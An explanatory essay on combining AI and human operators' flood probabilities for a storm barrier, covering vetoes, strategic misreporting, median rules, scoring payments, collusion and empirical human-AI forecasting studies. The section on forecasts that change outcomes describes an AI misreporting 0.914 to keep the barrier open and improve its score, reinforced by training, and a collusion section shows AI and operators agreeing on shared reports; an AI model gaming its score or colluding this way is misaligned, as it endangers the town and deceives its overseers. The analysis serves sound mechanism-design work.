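An approval step has a different weakness: someone has to answer. If the software needs permission to close the barrier and nobody responds, the barrier stays open, at an expected extra cost of 1.15. If the software closes the barrier unless somebody objects within ten minutes, the operators have the same formal power, but the barrier closes when nobody responds. The Maeslant Barrier's automatic closure is closer to the second arrangement.

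### When a veto brings the operators' credence back

Suppose the operators veto any action that rests on a probability they reject. The AI has a weight of 0.9 in the linear pool, and the software recommends closing when the pooled probability is above 0.8. The operators don't update on the AI's report. The table compares a veto that applies only to closing with one that applies to either recommendation.

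| AI | Operators | Pool | Recommendation | Veto on closing only | Veto on either act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.915 | Close | Open | Open |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.940 | Close | Close | Close |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.635 | Open | Open | Close |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.690 | Open | Open | Open |

In the last column, the barrier closes exactly when the operators' probability is above 0.8. With only two acts, vetoing one means choosing the other, so the operators effectively have all the weight and fitting the pool makes no difference. If the operators can veto only closing, the pool keeps some influence, because the barrier closes only when the pool's probability and the operators' probability are both above 0.8.

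More options don't necessarily help. Suppose the barrier can also half close, which costs 5 and reduces the loss from a flood to 4. At a flood probability of 0.915, the expected costs are 8 for closing fully, 8.66 for half closing and 9.15 for staying open. If the operators vetoed only full closure, the AI would half close. But at the operators' probability of 0.60, the expected costs are 7.4 for half closing and 6 for staying open, so operators who act on their own probability would veto half closing too.

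The owner could let operators veto closing the barrier only for reasons unrelated to the probability of a flood, such as a maintenance crew being inside it or closure being illegal. They could not veto simply because 0.915 seems too high. If they have evidence about the flood, such as the faulty gauge, they would enter it, and the software would recalculate the pool before anyone decided.

This keeps probability and authority separate, but a stop button that works only with an approved reason is a poor defence against a fault that nobody has anticipated, because the operators may sense that something is wrong with the AI before they can say what it is. Where such a fault could be catastrophic, the owner has good reason to give the operators an unrestricted veto. The owner should then accept that the operators' probability can decide the matter, and treat the pool mainly as advice to them.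 The most important question is then whether the operators learn from the AI's report. If it moves their probability to 0.90, they have no reason to use the veto tonight.

Even an unrestricted veto leaves a record that the owner can check. When the operators stop the barrier from closing at a pooled probability of 0.915, they lose an average of 1.15 if that probability is right and save an average of 2 if their own 0.60 is right. Over twenty such nights, the pooled probability implies about 18 floods and the operators' implies 12. The vetoes save money on average if floods follow fewer than 80% of them. If the share is higher, the operators can keep their authority, but they should defer to the pool more often.

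## Sources who know the rule and misreport

Operators without a veto may still be able to control the barrier by reporting a probability they don't believe. If they know the pooling rule and the AI's probability, they can calculate what to report to get the pooled probability they want.

In a linear pool where the AI has weight w and the operators report r, a pooled probability of t requires 0.95w + (1 − w)r = t, so

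r = (t − 0.95w) / (1 − w).

If the AI reports 0.95 and the two sources have equal weight, operators who want a pooled probability of t report 2t − 0.95. For a pool of 0.5, they report 0.05. Since they can't report less than zero, they can't push the pool below 0.475. More generally, changing one source's report can't move a linear pool by more than that source's weight.

The geometric pool's odds are 19^w times the operators' reported odds to the power 1 − w. Solving for the report gives

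reported odds = (target odds / 19^w)^(1/(1 − w)).

With equal weights, the operators report the target odds squared, divided by 19. For a pooled probability of 0.4, the target odds are 2/3, so they report odds of 0.0234, a probability of 0.023. Odds can be arbitrarily close to zero, so the operators can reach any pooled probability, and a report of zero is a veto. Under the multiplicative pool with a prior of 0.10, they report the target odds divided by 171.

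| Pooled probability the operators want | Report to a linear pool | Report to a geometric pool | Report to a multiplicative pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.457 | 0.023 |
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.106 | 0.0087 |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0058 |
| 0.40 | Out of reach | 0.023 | 0.0039 |

If the operators report their honest 0.60, the barrier stays open under the linear pool but closes under the geometric pool. They can keep it open under the geometric pool by lowering their report to 0.457, and nobody reading the log would find that number odd.

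Giving the operators a small weight limits the effect of a misreport much more in a linear pool than in a geometric one. If the AI's probability is 0.95 and it has nine tenths of the weight, the operators can't bring the linear pool below 0.855, but they can bring the geometric pool down to 0.8 by reporting about three in a million. The software can prevent this by refusing reports below 0.001, which keeps the geometric pool at or above 0.876. With equal weights, the same limit still lets the operators bring it down to 0.12.

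### When both sides exaggerate

The AI might exaggerate too. In *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules*, Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi (2024) analyze what happens when everyone exaggerates. In their example, two people divide a sum of money between an asset that pays if an event happens and one that pays if it doesn't. An equal-weight linear pool of their reported probabilities determines the division. Given their preferences, each wants the pool to equal their own probability. Each knows the other's beliefs, and neither will revise their own.

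Each person's best reply is twice their own probability minus the other's report, limited to the range from 0 to 1. With beliefs of 0.95 and 0.60, the first person reports 1, the second reports 0.20, and the pool is 0.60. Neither can then do better by changing their report. In general, the pool is the median of the two beliefs and 1/2. When both beliefs are on the same side of 1/2, the pool equals the belief closer to 1/2. When the beliefs are on opposite sides, such as 0.95 and 0.30, the reports are 1 and 0, and the pool is 0.50, which matches neither belief.

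With three or more outcomes, exaggeration can leave everyone worse off. Suppose one source gives "no flood", "shallow flood" and "deep flood" probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and the other gives them 0, 1/2 and 1/2. Honest reports average to 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. If both exaggerate, each puts 2/3 on the outcome that only it considers possible and 1/3 on a shallow flood, expecting the other to support the shallow flood. The average is then 1/3 for each outcome. Chambers and colleagues show that both sources would have preferred the honest average.

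The barrier is either open or closed, depending on which side of 0.8 the pooled probability falls. With equal weights, a report of zero keeps the linear pool at or below 0.5 whatever the other source reports. A party that wants the barrier open can therefore ensure that it is by reporting zero.

### Medians and Moulin's theorem

A source has single-peaked preferences if it has a favourite pooled probability and, among values on the same side of that favourite, never prefers a further one to a nearer one. Some rules are strategy-proof, meaning that no source with such preferences can get a better result than by reporting its favourite.

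The economist Hervé Moulin found all such rules in 1980. *Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty* (Laraki and Varloot, 2021) restates his theorem that a strategy-proof rule that treats n sources alike takes the median of their reports and n + 1 fixed values, known as phantom voters. If the rule must also return the shared report whenever all sources agree, one phantom is 0 and another is 1. Removing these two doesn't change the median, so a rule for two sources takes the median of their reports and one fixed value.

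Suppose the AI's probability is 0.95, the operators' is 0.60 and the fixed value is 0.5. The median is 0.60, which is what the operators want. The AI wants a higher number, but any report above 0.60 leaves the median unchanged and any report below 0.60 lowers it. The same reasoning applies to any source and any fixed value, because a source that misreports can move the median only away from the value it wants. According to *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022), these rules also resist groups of sources acting together.

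The owner has to choose the fixed value. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) shows that evenly spaced values, which for two sources means 0.5, give the highest expected welfare if favourites are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and sources dislike distance from them. Those assumptions poorly describe a river that floods on one night in ten. For the barrier, it matters mainly whether the fixed value is above or below 0.8. With a lower value, the barrier closes only when both sources report above 0.8, while with a higher one, either source can close it alone.

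Moulin also covered rules that treat sources differently. The owner could let the AI alone raise the pool as far as 0.9 and the operators alone only as far as 0.3. To go above a source's limit, both reports would have to be at least as high as the resulting pool. If the AI reports 0.95 and the operators report 0.60, the pool is 0.90. If the reports are swapped, it is 0.60.

The drawback of this protection is that the rule ignores the strength of evidence. With a fixed value of 0.5, the AI could move from 0.95 to 0.9999 without changing the pool. Two reports of 0.75 give 0.75 even if they rest on separate evidence that together supports 0.90. But an owner whose sources exaggerate may already have lost that information. In the example from Chambers and colleagues, the linear pool of two exaggerated reports equals the median of the two honest reports and 0.5. Switching to the median would leave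 the pool unchanged and let the owner log honest reports.

Under a strategy-proof rule, a source does best by reporting the pooled probability it most wants, which may not be its credence. An operator who thinks a flood has a probability of 0.85, but wants the barrier open for the sake of several ships, would still report 0.80 or less. The effect on the ships should be counted in the utilities instead.

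The median also stops working once there are more than two outcomes. In *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2023) count a rule as manipulable if a source can ever move the pooled probability of any event towards its own by misreporting. They prove that only dictatorships avoid this while preserving unanimity, unless the rule covers just one event and its negation. Their proof shows that a non-manipulable rule must satisfy eventwise independence. Only linear pools satisfy both this and unanimity preservation, and a source with only part of the weight in a linear pool can always exaggerate.

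Because water levels have an order, a rule can remove some of the incentive to misreport. Laraki and Varloot apply median-type rules to the probability that the water stays below each mark. No source can then gain on any of these probabilities by misreporting, even if nobody knows in advance which mark will matter. Sources may still gain on the probability that the water stops between two marks.

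### Paying for accuracy

The owner could instead pay sources by a strictly proper scoring rule, under which honesty gives the highest expected payment. Suppose the operators receive a fee minus K times their Brier score. An operator who believes the probability is p but reports r expects a Brier score of p(1 − p) + (r − p)², so misreporting costs the operator K(r − p)² on average.

A small lie therefore reduces the operators' expected payment very little. Reporting 0.457 instead of 0.60 lowers it by 0.0204K. By their own probability, the town's expected loss is 6 if the barrier stays open and 8 if it is closed, so the lie gains them 2 if they care about the town's losses as much as the owner does. The payment then deters them only if K is above 98, nearly ten times the loss from a flood. If they care only a hundredth as much, K can be about 1. In 2012, Craig Boutilier proposed that the decision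 maker compensate experts when it takes an act they dislike, so that they become indifferent between the acts. To set the compensation, the owner has to know how strongly the operators prefer one act to the other.

A prize for the best score is worse than no payment, because it rewards extreme reports. Suppose eleven forecasters all believe the probability of a flood tonight is about 0.60, and the lowest Brier score wins. A report of 1 wins or ties if there is a flood, which has about a 60% chance. An honest report of 0.60 almost never wins, because someone else will have reported a little more or a little less. Witkowski and co-authors have studied how to run forecasting competitions without this problem.

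Sources can also be motivated by influence. If weights depend on track records, an operator can earn weight by reporting honestly on calm nights, then lie on a night that matters. Neyman and Roughgarden's guarantee for learned weights doesn't protect against this, because it assumes that sources are roughly calibrated.

### Scores for acts nobody took

Paying sources becomes harder when they forecast the results of different acts, because the owner sees the result of only one. In a decision market, experts forecast the result of each possible act, and the decision maker uses those forecasts to choose an act. Robin Hanson, who proposed such markets in 1999, suggested cancelling the bets on acts that nobody took. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* points out that someone who manipulates a market loses no money if it is then cancelled.

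*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example based on an insight from Othman and Sandholm. A company will invest in whichever of solar and wind is more likely to make a profit. The current market probability of profit is 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert to report thinks the probability for solar is only 1/3 and agrees about wind. Experts earn money for improving the previous forecast for the chosen investment. If this expert is honest, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast hasn't changed. If the expert claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which the expert thinks is the worse investment, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

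Chen and colleagues prove that strict incentives for honesty require the decision maker to choose every act with some positive probability. For the barrier, this would mean occasionally leaving it open at random before a likely flood. The probability could be tiny, but *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) warns that this makes the rewards erratic and the decision maker's worst losses large. It proposes asking for forecasts of a proxy instead and using them to choose the act without randomising.

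Whether the town floods depends on whether the barrier is closed, but the water on the seaward side rises to much the same height either way. The owner should use that height as a proxy and define the event by a gauge on the seaward side, so that every forecast can be scored.

### Collusion

Two sources paid by the same scoring rule can raise their joint payment by agreeing to report the same number. Suppose the AI and its operators are paid by Brier score, where lower is better, and both report the average of their probabilities, 0.775. Their combined score falls from 0.1625 to 0.1013 if there is a flood, and from 1.2625 to 1.2013 if there isn't. They gain 0.061 in either case.

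SangIn Chun and Ross Shachter showed in 2011 that such collusion is possible under any proper scoring rule on a yes/no question. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, extend the result to more outcomes for most common scoring rules. The best number for the colluders to agree on depends on how much a source's reward differs between a flood and no flood. Under the Brier score, that difference rises linearly with the reported probability, so the colluders average their probabilities. Under the log score, the difference is the log-odds, so they use the geometric pool.

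The owner should therefore pay by the score that matches the pool. If the owner pays by the Brier score but uses a geometric pool, collusion lowers the pooled probability from 0.842 to 0.775 and the barrier stays open. With a linear pool, which matches the Brier score, the result is 0.775 whether or not the sources collude. Collusion still deprives the owner of the two separate track records needed to set weights and corrections. In 2021, Neyman and Roughgarden described it as an open question whether any payment scheme could leave colluders with nothing to gain.

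### Forecasts that change what happens

An AI can have an incentive to misreport even if it doesn't care whether the barrier closes. Suppose its developers score it on whether the town floods, and the software uses the equal-weight geometric pool. If the AI reports its actual probability of 0.95, the pool is 0.842, the barrier closes, the town stays dry, and the AI gets a poor Brier score of 0.90. If it reports 0.914, the pool is just under 0.80, the barrier stays open, the town probably floods, and the AI expects a much better score of 0.049.

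Researchers call forecasts that influence their own outcomes performative predictions, and Oesterheld and co-authors have studied which scoring rules keep forecasters honest when making them. Suppose a flood warning leads people upstream to open their sluices, so that announcing a probability of 0.9 makes a flood 90% likely, announcing 0.5 makes it 50% likely and announcing 0.1 makes it 10% likely. All three forecasts are accurate, but their expected Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.09, 0.25 and 0.09. The score is therefore better at either extreme than in the middle, and it is the same whether the forecast makes a flood likely or unlikely.

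The AI can do all of this without intending to deceive. If developers train it on nights when its own reports moved the barrier, training will reinforce whatever reports scored well, including 0.914. Training it on old records, where its reports could not have affected anything, doesn't create this incentive, and neither does scoring it on the seaward gauge. Training it on how often operators follow its advice would also be a mistake, because that would reward persuasive numbers more than accurate ones.

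### Telling strategy from error

A false report can come from a faulty gauge, poor calibration or a wish to steer the decision, and you can't tell which from a single report. Recalibration can correct a source that always exaggerates by the same amount, whatever its reason. But a source that wants to steer the decision can learn the correction and exaggerate more to offset it.

An honest error depends on the source's evidence, while a strategic report also depends on the pooling rule, the threshold and the other source's number, and this difference is the best clue to deliberate misreporting. Operators who learn from the AI, or defer to it, move towards its forecast. Operators who are trying to hold a linear pool at 0.60 lower their report as the AI's forecast rises, reporting 0.40 when the AI's forecast is 0.80 and 0.25 when it is 0.95. An owner could look for this pattern by showing the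 operators the AI's forecast only some of the time. Hiding it also makes precise manipulation harder.

Direct evidence would have to compare what sources report with what they believe. Chambers and colleagues say that exaggeration seems pervasive in environmental and health issues, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't measure it. Laraki and Varloot mention controversies over conflicts of interest on advisory committees to the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency follows the committees' recommendations about 70% of the time. Such conflicts give experts a motive to misreport but don't show that any of them did.

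The hedging that Alur and colleagues found in language models is ambiguous evidence of strategic misreporting. If it comes from training on human ratings, that training rewarded something other than accuracy. But a model that hedges the same way under every pooling rule isn't hedging to influence the pooled probability.

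## Whether human-machine pools beat their parts

Pooling honest reports is worthwhile only if the pool is more accurate than the better source alone. By the formula for the best weight, the less accurate source should get weight in a linear pool only if its Brier score is worse by less than the average squared difference between the two sources' probabilities. A source can therefore be useless to a pool because it is far less accurate than its partner or because the two nearly always give the same probability.

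Experiments have found both gains and losses from pooling human and machine forecasts. *Hybrid Intelligence Forecasting*, a review of the field, concludes that hybrid systems often improve accuracy, but that significant gaps remain in how researchers handle the correlation between the two.

### Adding machines to a crowd

In 2019 IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran a competition to test whether machine models could improve crowd forecasts. Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues describe their entry, SAGE, in *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (2023). Over eight months, 547 people used SAGE, and a control group of 538 used a platform with no machine forecasts. The 398 questions covered topics such as flu cases, oil prices and elections. Some SAGE users saw only historical data, while others could also see a simple statistical model's forecast on the 177 questions that had one.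 The best-scoring version of SAGE pooled everyone's forecasts with the models', counting a model as eight average forecasters on questions with a clear data series and as four on the rest.

The best SAGE pool scored 0.3065 and the best control pool 0.3398, on a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2. That is an improvement of about 10%, but hardly any of it came from adding machine forecasts. When Benjamin and colleagues separated the effects of the system's components, SAGE's way of combining human forecasts accounted for 0.010 of the 0.033 difference. Adding forecasts from SAGE's own users brought the total to 0.032, and the machine forecasts added the last 0.001.

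The models may have helped mainly through the people who saw their forecasts. About two thirds of SAGE's users could see model forecasts, so some of the models' information was already in the pool before the software added the models directly. But those users also doubled the size of the crowd, which could have improved the pool by itself. On questions that the strongest model could answer, the pool of people who could see model forecasts was 6% more accurate than the pool of those who couldn't. Adding the model directly improved accuracy by another 2% to 3%. None of these effects was statistically significant on its own.

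Machine forecasts were more useful when there were fewer human forecasters. When Benjamin and colleagues removed forecasters at random, the pool that included the models lost less accuracy than the pool without them. This is encouraging for a control room with two operators.

The models and the best human-only pool were about equally accurate on average, but their scores across questions had a correlation of only 0.3, so they often did badly on different questions. The researchers found no clear way to tell in advance which source would be better. Their best attempt to predict which model forecasts would beat the crowd scored 0.60 on a scale where guessing scores 0.50. An owner who can't tell which source will be more accurate on a given question has a good reason to use both.

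Language models later replaced such statistical models. Halawi and colleagues, in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), gave a language-model system a weight of 0.2 and a human crowd 0.8. Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *FORECASTGYM*, cite this as a case where a weighted blend beat both its parts. They tried the same weights with newer models and got a different result.

### Pooling with a market price

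Tao and colleagues used prediction markets instead of a crowd. Traders in these markets buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. A year earlier, Alur and colleagues had tested their system, AIA Forecaster, against market prices. They used 322 markets on politics, economics and technology that closed in April and May 2025, and forecast each at five dates, for 1,610 questions in total. They also used 76 questions that ForecastBench had taken from forecasting platforms. For each set, they fitted the two weights that gave the best Brier score, then tested the pool on questions left out of the fitting.

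Tao and colleagues collected 150 questions from the markets Polymarket and Kalshi in September 2026, and 144 settled in time for scoring. They skipped events priced below 10% or above 90%. Every two days they saved search results for each question. After the outcomes were known, four language models made forecasts from the saved results without access to the market prices. All four models came out before the questions opened, so none could have learned the answers in training.

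In the table, the AI's score for the third set is the score of the four models' average forecast on the last date before each event. The average squared disagreement follows from the reported scores and weights.

| Questions | AI | Market | Average squared disagreement | Weight on the less accurate source | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alur and colleagues, busy markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.045 | 0.33 (AI) | 0.106 |
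| Alur and colleagues, ForecastBench | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.029 | 0.14 (market) | 0.079 |
| Tao and colleagues | 0.219 | 0.176 | 0.035 | 0.20 (AI) | 0.179 |

On the busy markets, the AI's score was 0.015 worse than the market price's, well below their average squared disagreement of 0.045. The formula predicts a gain of 0.005 from pooling, which matches the reported result. The 95% confidence interval for the AI's weight is 0.12 to 0.47. This interval is probably too narrow if the calculation treated all 1,610 questions as independent, because the five questions about each market share an outcome.

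In the ForecastBench set, the AI's forecasts were better than the market's. Giving the market the best possible weight could have improved the AI's score by only about 0.0005. Fitting that weight to 76 questions worsened the score by more than that, so the pool did worse than the AI alone.

The models in the third test did not meet the condition, because their gap of 0.043 exceeds the average squared disagreement of 0.035. The formula gives them a slightly negative weight, so even a weight much smaller than 0.2 would not have helped. With equal weights the pool scored 0.189. Including the models hurts slightly less over all forecast dates, where the best weight is about zero and a weight of 0.2 raises the score only from 0.199 to 0.200. Tao and colleagues report no confidence intervals for these pools, and a difference of 0.001 or 0.003 on 144 questions could easily be due to chance.

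Error correlation gives the same explanation. The weaker source's weight turns negative once the correlation exceeds a limit equal to the better source's typical error divided by the weaker source's. On the busy markets the implied correlation is 0.81, below the limit of 0.94. In the third test it is 0.92, above the limit of 0.90. Both correlations are high because the sources forecast the same outcome, so how each compares with its limit matters more than its size.

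Part of the difference between the two tests may come from how the AI gathered its evidence. Alur and colleagues let their agents choose their own searches and follow up on what they found, whereas the models in the other test read only the saved excerpts. For one new album, every search engine returned first-week sales projections of at most 46,000 copies. The market gave a 99% chance of more than 50,000, and the album sold 61,000. But the models were ahead of the market on whether a title's average review score would exceed 90. Their forecasts rose sharply when reviews appeared online the day after release, while the market stayed below 0.50. Pooling helps on questions like the second one, but there were too few of them to offset questions like the first.

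These weights don't transfer well. The same AI system and method gave the AI a weight of 0.33 on one set of questions and human forecasts and 0.86 on another. If the barrier's owner used these weights in a linear pool of the AI's 0.95 and the operators' 0.60, the first would give a flood probability of 0.72 and the barrier would stay open, while the second would give 0.90 and it would close.

### Letting the AI or the operators do the combining

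An owner could skip the formula and show one source the other's forecast. Alur and colleagues tried this on the ForecastBench market questions.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| AI without search, price hidden | 0.116 |
| AI without search, price shown | 0.103 |
| Market price alone | 0.096 |
| AI with search, price hidden | 0.085 |
| AI with search, price shown | 0.075 |

The AI did worse than the market price when it could see the price but couldn't search. With search, it beat the price even without seeing it, and seeing it helped further. The AI's score was also 0.075 in the earlier test where pooling failed, so its forecast there may have already taken the price into account. If so, the pool counted the price twice, and the test is weak evidence about whether the market could have improved an independent forecast.

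Tao and colleagues also showed the market price to one of their models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, while letting it place simulated trades. The model kept about half of its disagreement with the market. Its Brier score improved by 0.018 but was still 0.010 worse than the market's, so the owner would again have done better to use the price alone.

People can also combine a model's probabilities with their own judgment. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) reports a pilot study in which teams of three forecast Polymarket questions, some with a language model and some without. Each person entered their own forecast. Ming then sorted those who had used a model by how they had worked with it.

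| Forecaster | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone (average of four models) | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

The people with AI averaged about 0.135 overall, slightly better than those without it and much worse than the models alone. The nine who used the AI to check their guess did worse than if they had answered 0.50 every time. The best group's average was slightly worse than the market's, although Ming describes that group as matching or exceeding the market.

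The differences between groups are large, but they don't show that the groups' ways of working caused them. Ming assigned the labels after watching people work, and the best group also scored higher on tests of curiosity, intellectual humility and reasoning. Teammates discussed the same questions, so their forecasts weren't independent, and an analysis of individuals understates the uncertainty. Ming plans a larger study with preregistered definitions of the three styles.

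The overall pattern has appeared elsewhere. Ming cites studies in which people with access to a capable model did worse than the model alone, including a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. These results are a reason for the barrier's owner to record both numbers and combine them with a fixed formula instead of asking a tired operator to do it mentally, but they don't show that such a formula would beat the AI.

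### When one source is far ahead

Equal weights can do real harm if one source is much better than the other. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, asked people and language models which of 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. Fundraising was still under way, so nobody could know the answer. Each model made 870 comparisons, covering every pair of projects in both orders. The human forecasters were 346 managers recruited online, who compared pairs, and three investors with MBAs, who ranked all the projects.

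The measure was rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and around 0 for a random one. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74 and the best investor scored 0.45. Combining their rankings gave 0.67, better than the investor but worse than the model. If the combination weighted the two rankings equally, their correlation with each other was roughly 0.58. Equal weighting would have beaten the model only if that correlation had been below about 0.29. At 0.58, the best weights in hindsight would have given the investor's ranking almost no influence.

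This comparison sets a higher bar for pooling than a real decision would, because Csaszar and colleagues picked the best model after they knew the outcomes, whereas an owner has to choose one beforehand. When they repeated the exercise with 26 other projects, the models' rankings in the two rounds had a correlation of only 0.54, so the earlier winner was far from a safe choice. An average can be worse than the best source in hindsight and still be better than the source the owner would have picked. Thirty projects are also too few to separate close competitors. Combining the two best models gave 0.77, which was not a statistically significant improvement over 0.74.

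The managers' overall accuracy also understated how well they picked the best projects, which matters for a decision with a threshold. Their combined ranking had a correlation of just 0.19 with the outcomes, but the five projects it ranked highest raised 85% as much money as the true top five. The best investor's five raised only 50% as much. The managers made most of their mistakes among mediocre projects. Similarly, operators whose average score is poor could still be worth consulting if they are good on the few nights when the probability of a flood is near 0.8.

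The same method can also give different results in different subjects. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) compared three kinds of prediction market on whether published research findings would hold up when repeated. It reports that a market with both human and AI traders had the lowest error in one field, while markets with only human traders did best in two others.

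Another option is to consult a second person only when the AI and the first person disagree. In the hybrid confirmation tree, which Berger and co-authors study, the AI and one person decide independently. If they agree, their decision stands, and if they don't, a second person decides. For the barrier, the AI's 0.95 favours closing and the first operator's 0.60 favours staying open, so a second operator would decide. Two people must therefore agree to overrule the AI. If everyone's errors are independent and the AI is right 90% of the time, the tree beats following the AI only if each person is right more than 75% of the time. Two operators watching the same gauge would need to do better than that, because they are likely to make the same mistakes. The tree saves the second operator's time on most nights, but it counts an operator's 0.60 the same as a 0.05.

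### How people and AI now compare

Whether operators can still improve on an AI's forecasts depends partly on how much the AI has improved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) ranks a system from Cassi AI first, with entries from xAI and Google DeepMind close behind. Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the median superforecaster forecast on market questions. On questions built from data series, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results.

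"Parity" here means that the test could not detect a difference. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance 41% of the time. The figures for the xAI and Google entries were 14% to 16%. The Forecasting Research Institute warns that its adjustment for the age of the superforecasters' 2024 predictions becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

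Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. The superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are normally central to their method. Many of the "market questions" also look like data lookups, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Despite Good Judgment's commercial interest, these are fair criticisms of the test's design.

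For pooling, the most important objection to AI forecasts is that they may copy the market. Good Judgment cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. An AI that repeats the market can look as accurate as the market while adding nothing to a pool that already contains the price. In a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, an AI system did about as well as the market and, according to its own explanations, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Superforecasters gave the September 2025 rate cut a 100% chance, higher than both the AI and the market. The cut happened, but a forecast of 100% would have acted as a veto in a geometric pool.

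Live tournaments avoid the problem of old human data. Metaculus ran one from January to April 2026 with 173 bots and 297 scored questions. Its team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by a statistically insignificant 1.25 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, calls such results closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head tests.

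The best AI systems and the best human forecasters therefore seem roughly level on ordinary public questions, which is a good reason to pool their forecasts rather than drop either source. When two sources are equally accurate, an equal-weight linear pool has a Brier score lower than theirs by a quarter of their average squared disagreement. If that average is 0.03, the gain is 0.0075, which is larger than the gain on the busy markets. If AI keeps improving, people will have to disagree with it more often, and for better reasons, for their forecasts to deserve any weight in the pool.

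### Crowds are not operators

Few of these tests involved anyone like the people who run a flood barrier. A market price reflects the opinions of many traders with money at stake. Each superforecaster forecast on ForecastBench is the median of about eight people's forecasts. SAGE's forecasters came from an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and Ming recruited by flyer in Berkeley. The managers and investors in the Kickstarter study are probably the closest to operators, but they weren't responsible for any of the projects.

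Operators would probably be less accurate than these groups on public information. On the July 2024 ForecastBench questions, AIA Forecaster scored 0.108, the superforecasters 0.111 and the median member of the public 0.145. If the barrier's operators were as far behind the AI as the public, they would deserve weight only if the average squared disagreement exceeded 0.037, a typical gap of more than 0.19 between the two probabilities. If the average squared disagreement were 0.06, the operators' weight would be 0.19, tonight's linear pool would be 0.88, and the barrier would close.

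But the tests also left out the local knowledge that operators are most likely to add. Csaszar and colleagues gave every forecaster the same standard summary of each project, and they caution that the result may not hold where people have richer information or can affect the outcome themselves. An AI that matches superforecasters on public questions may still not know that a gauge is faulty or that a lock-keeper has called with news. When operators disagree with the AI because of something like this, their disagreement is more informative than an equal gap between two forecasters who have read the same news.

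The questions also differ. An AI that controls a barrier needs a conditional forecast, the probability that the town will flood if the barrier stays open. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and that experts there thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on them. This may matter less for the barrier than for a new economic policy, because hydrologists understand well what high water does to an open barrier.

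Market tests may therefore lead an owner to give the operators too much weight, because a market is usually more accurate than two people in a control room, or too little, because the operators know things that no trader does. To tell which error is larger, the owner needs the barrier's own record from nights when the AI and the operators reported independently.

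## Averages against log-odds: which rule wins on data

An owner with such a record must still choose between averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds. Several researchers have tested both rules on the same forecasts. Their results conflict, partly because which rule does better can depend on how the forecasts are scored.

### Each score has its own pool

Neyman and Roughgarden show that each proper scoring rule has a matching pooling method. The linear pool matches the Brier score and the geometric pool matches the log score. The matching pool gives the largest guaranteed improvement in score over picking a source at random, whether or not a flood comes.

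On a yes/no question, such as whether a flood will come, raising the pool's probability improves its score if the flood comes and worsens it if it doesn't. The smaller of the pool's two possible improvements over the sources' average score is therefore largest when the two are equal. They are equal when the gap between the pool's scores with and without a flood is the average of the sources' gaps. As with colluding sources, this means averaging probabilities under the Brier score and log-odds under the log score.

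The table shows how much each pool improves on a random pick for the barrier's reports of 0.95 and 0.60.

| Pool | Brier, flood | Brier, no flood | Log, flood | Log, no flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 0.775 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.026 | 0.464 |
| Geometric, 0.842 | 0.056 | −0.078 | 0.109 | 0.109 |

The linear pool never does worse than a random pick under either score, but the geometric pool can do worse under the Brier score, as it does here if no flood comes.

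The guarantee doesn't mean that a pool will beat the better source. It also applies only to the worst case, regardless of how often each outcome happens. The geometric pool has the better average under both scores if floods follow more than about 81% of nights with these two reports, and the linear pool does if they follow fewer. So the linear pool won't always have the better average Brier score.

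The choice of score has more influence on which combining rule wins when a contest covers many questions, because the log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. A few extreme forecasts can therefore decide a contest under the log score but hardly affect the result under the Brier score.

### How far apart the rules are

For most forecasts, the two rules give similar results. If two reports both lie between 0.2 and 0.8, the linear and geometric pools never differ by more than about 0.02. In Neyman and Roughgarden's example, a meteorologist has three weather models that give a 10%, 25% and 70% chance that a hurricane will hit Miami. The linear pool gives 0.35 and the geometric pool gives 0.31.

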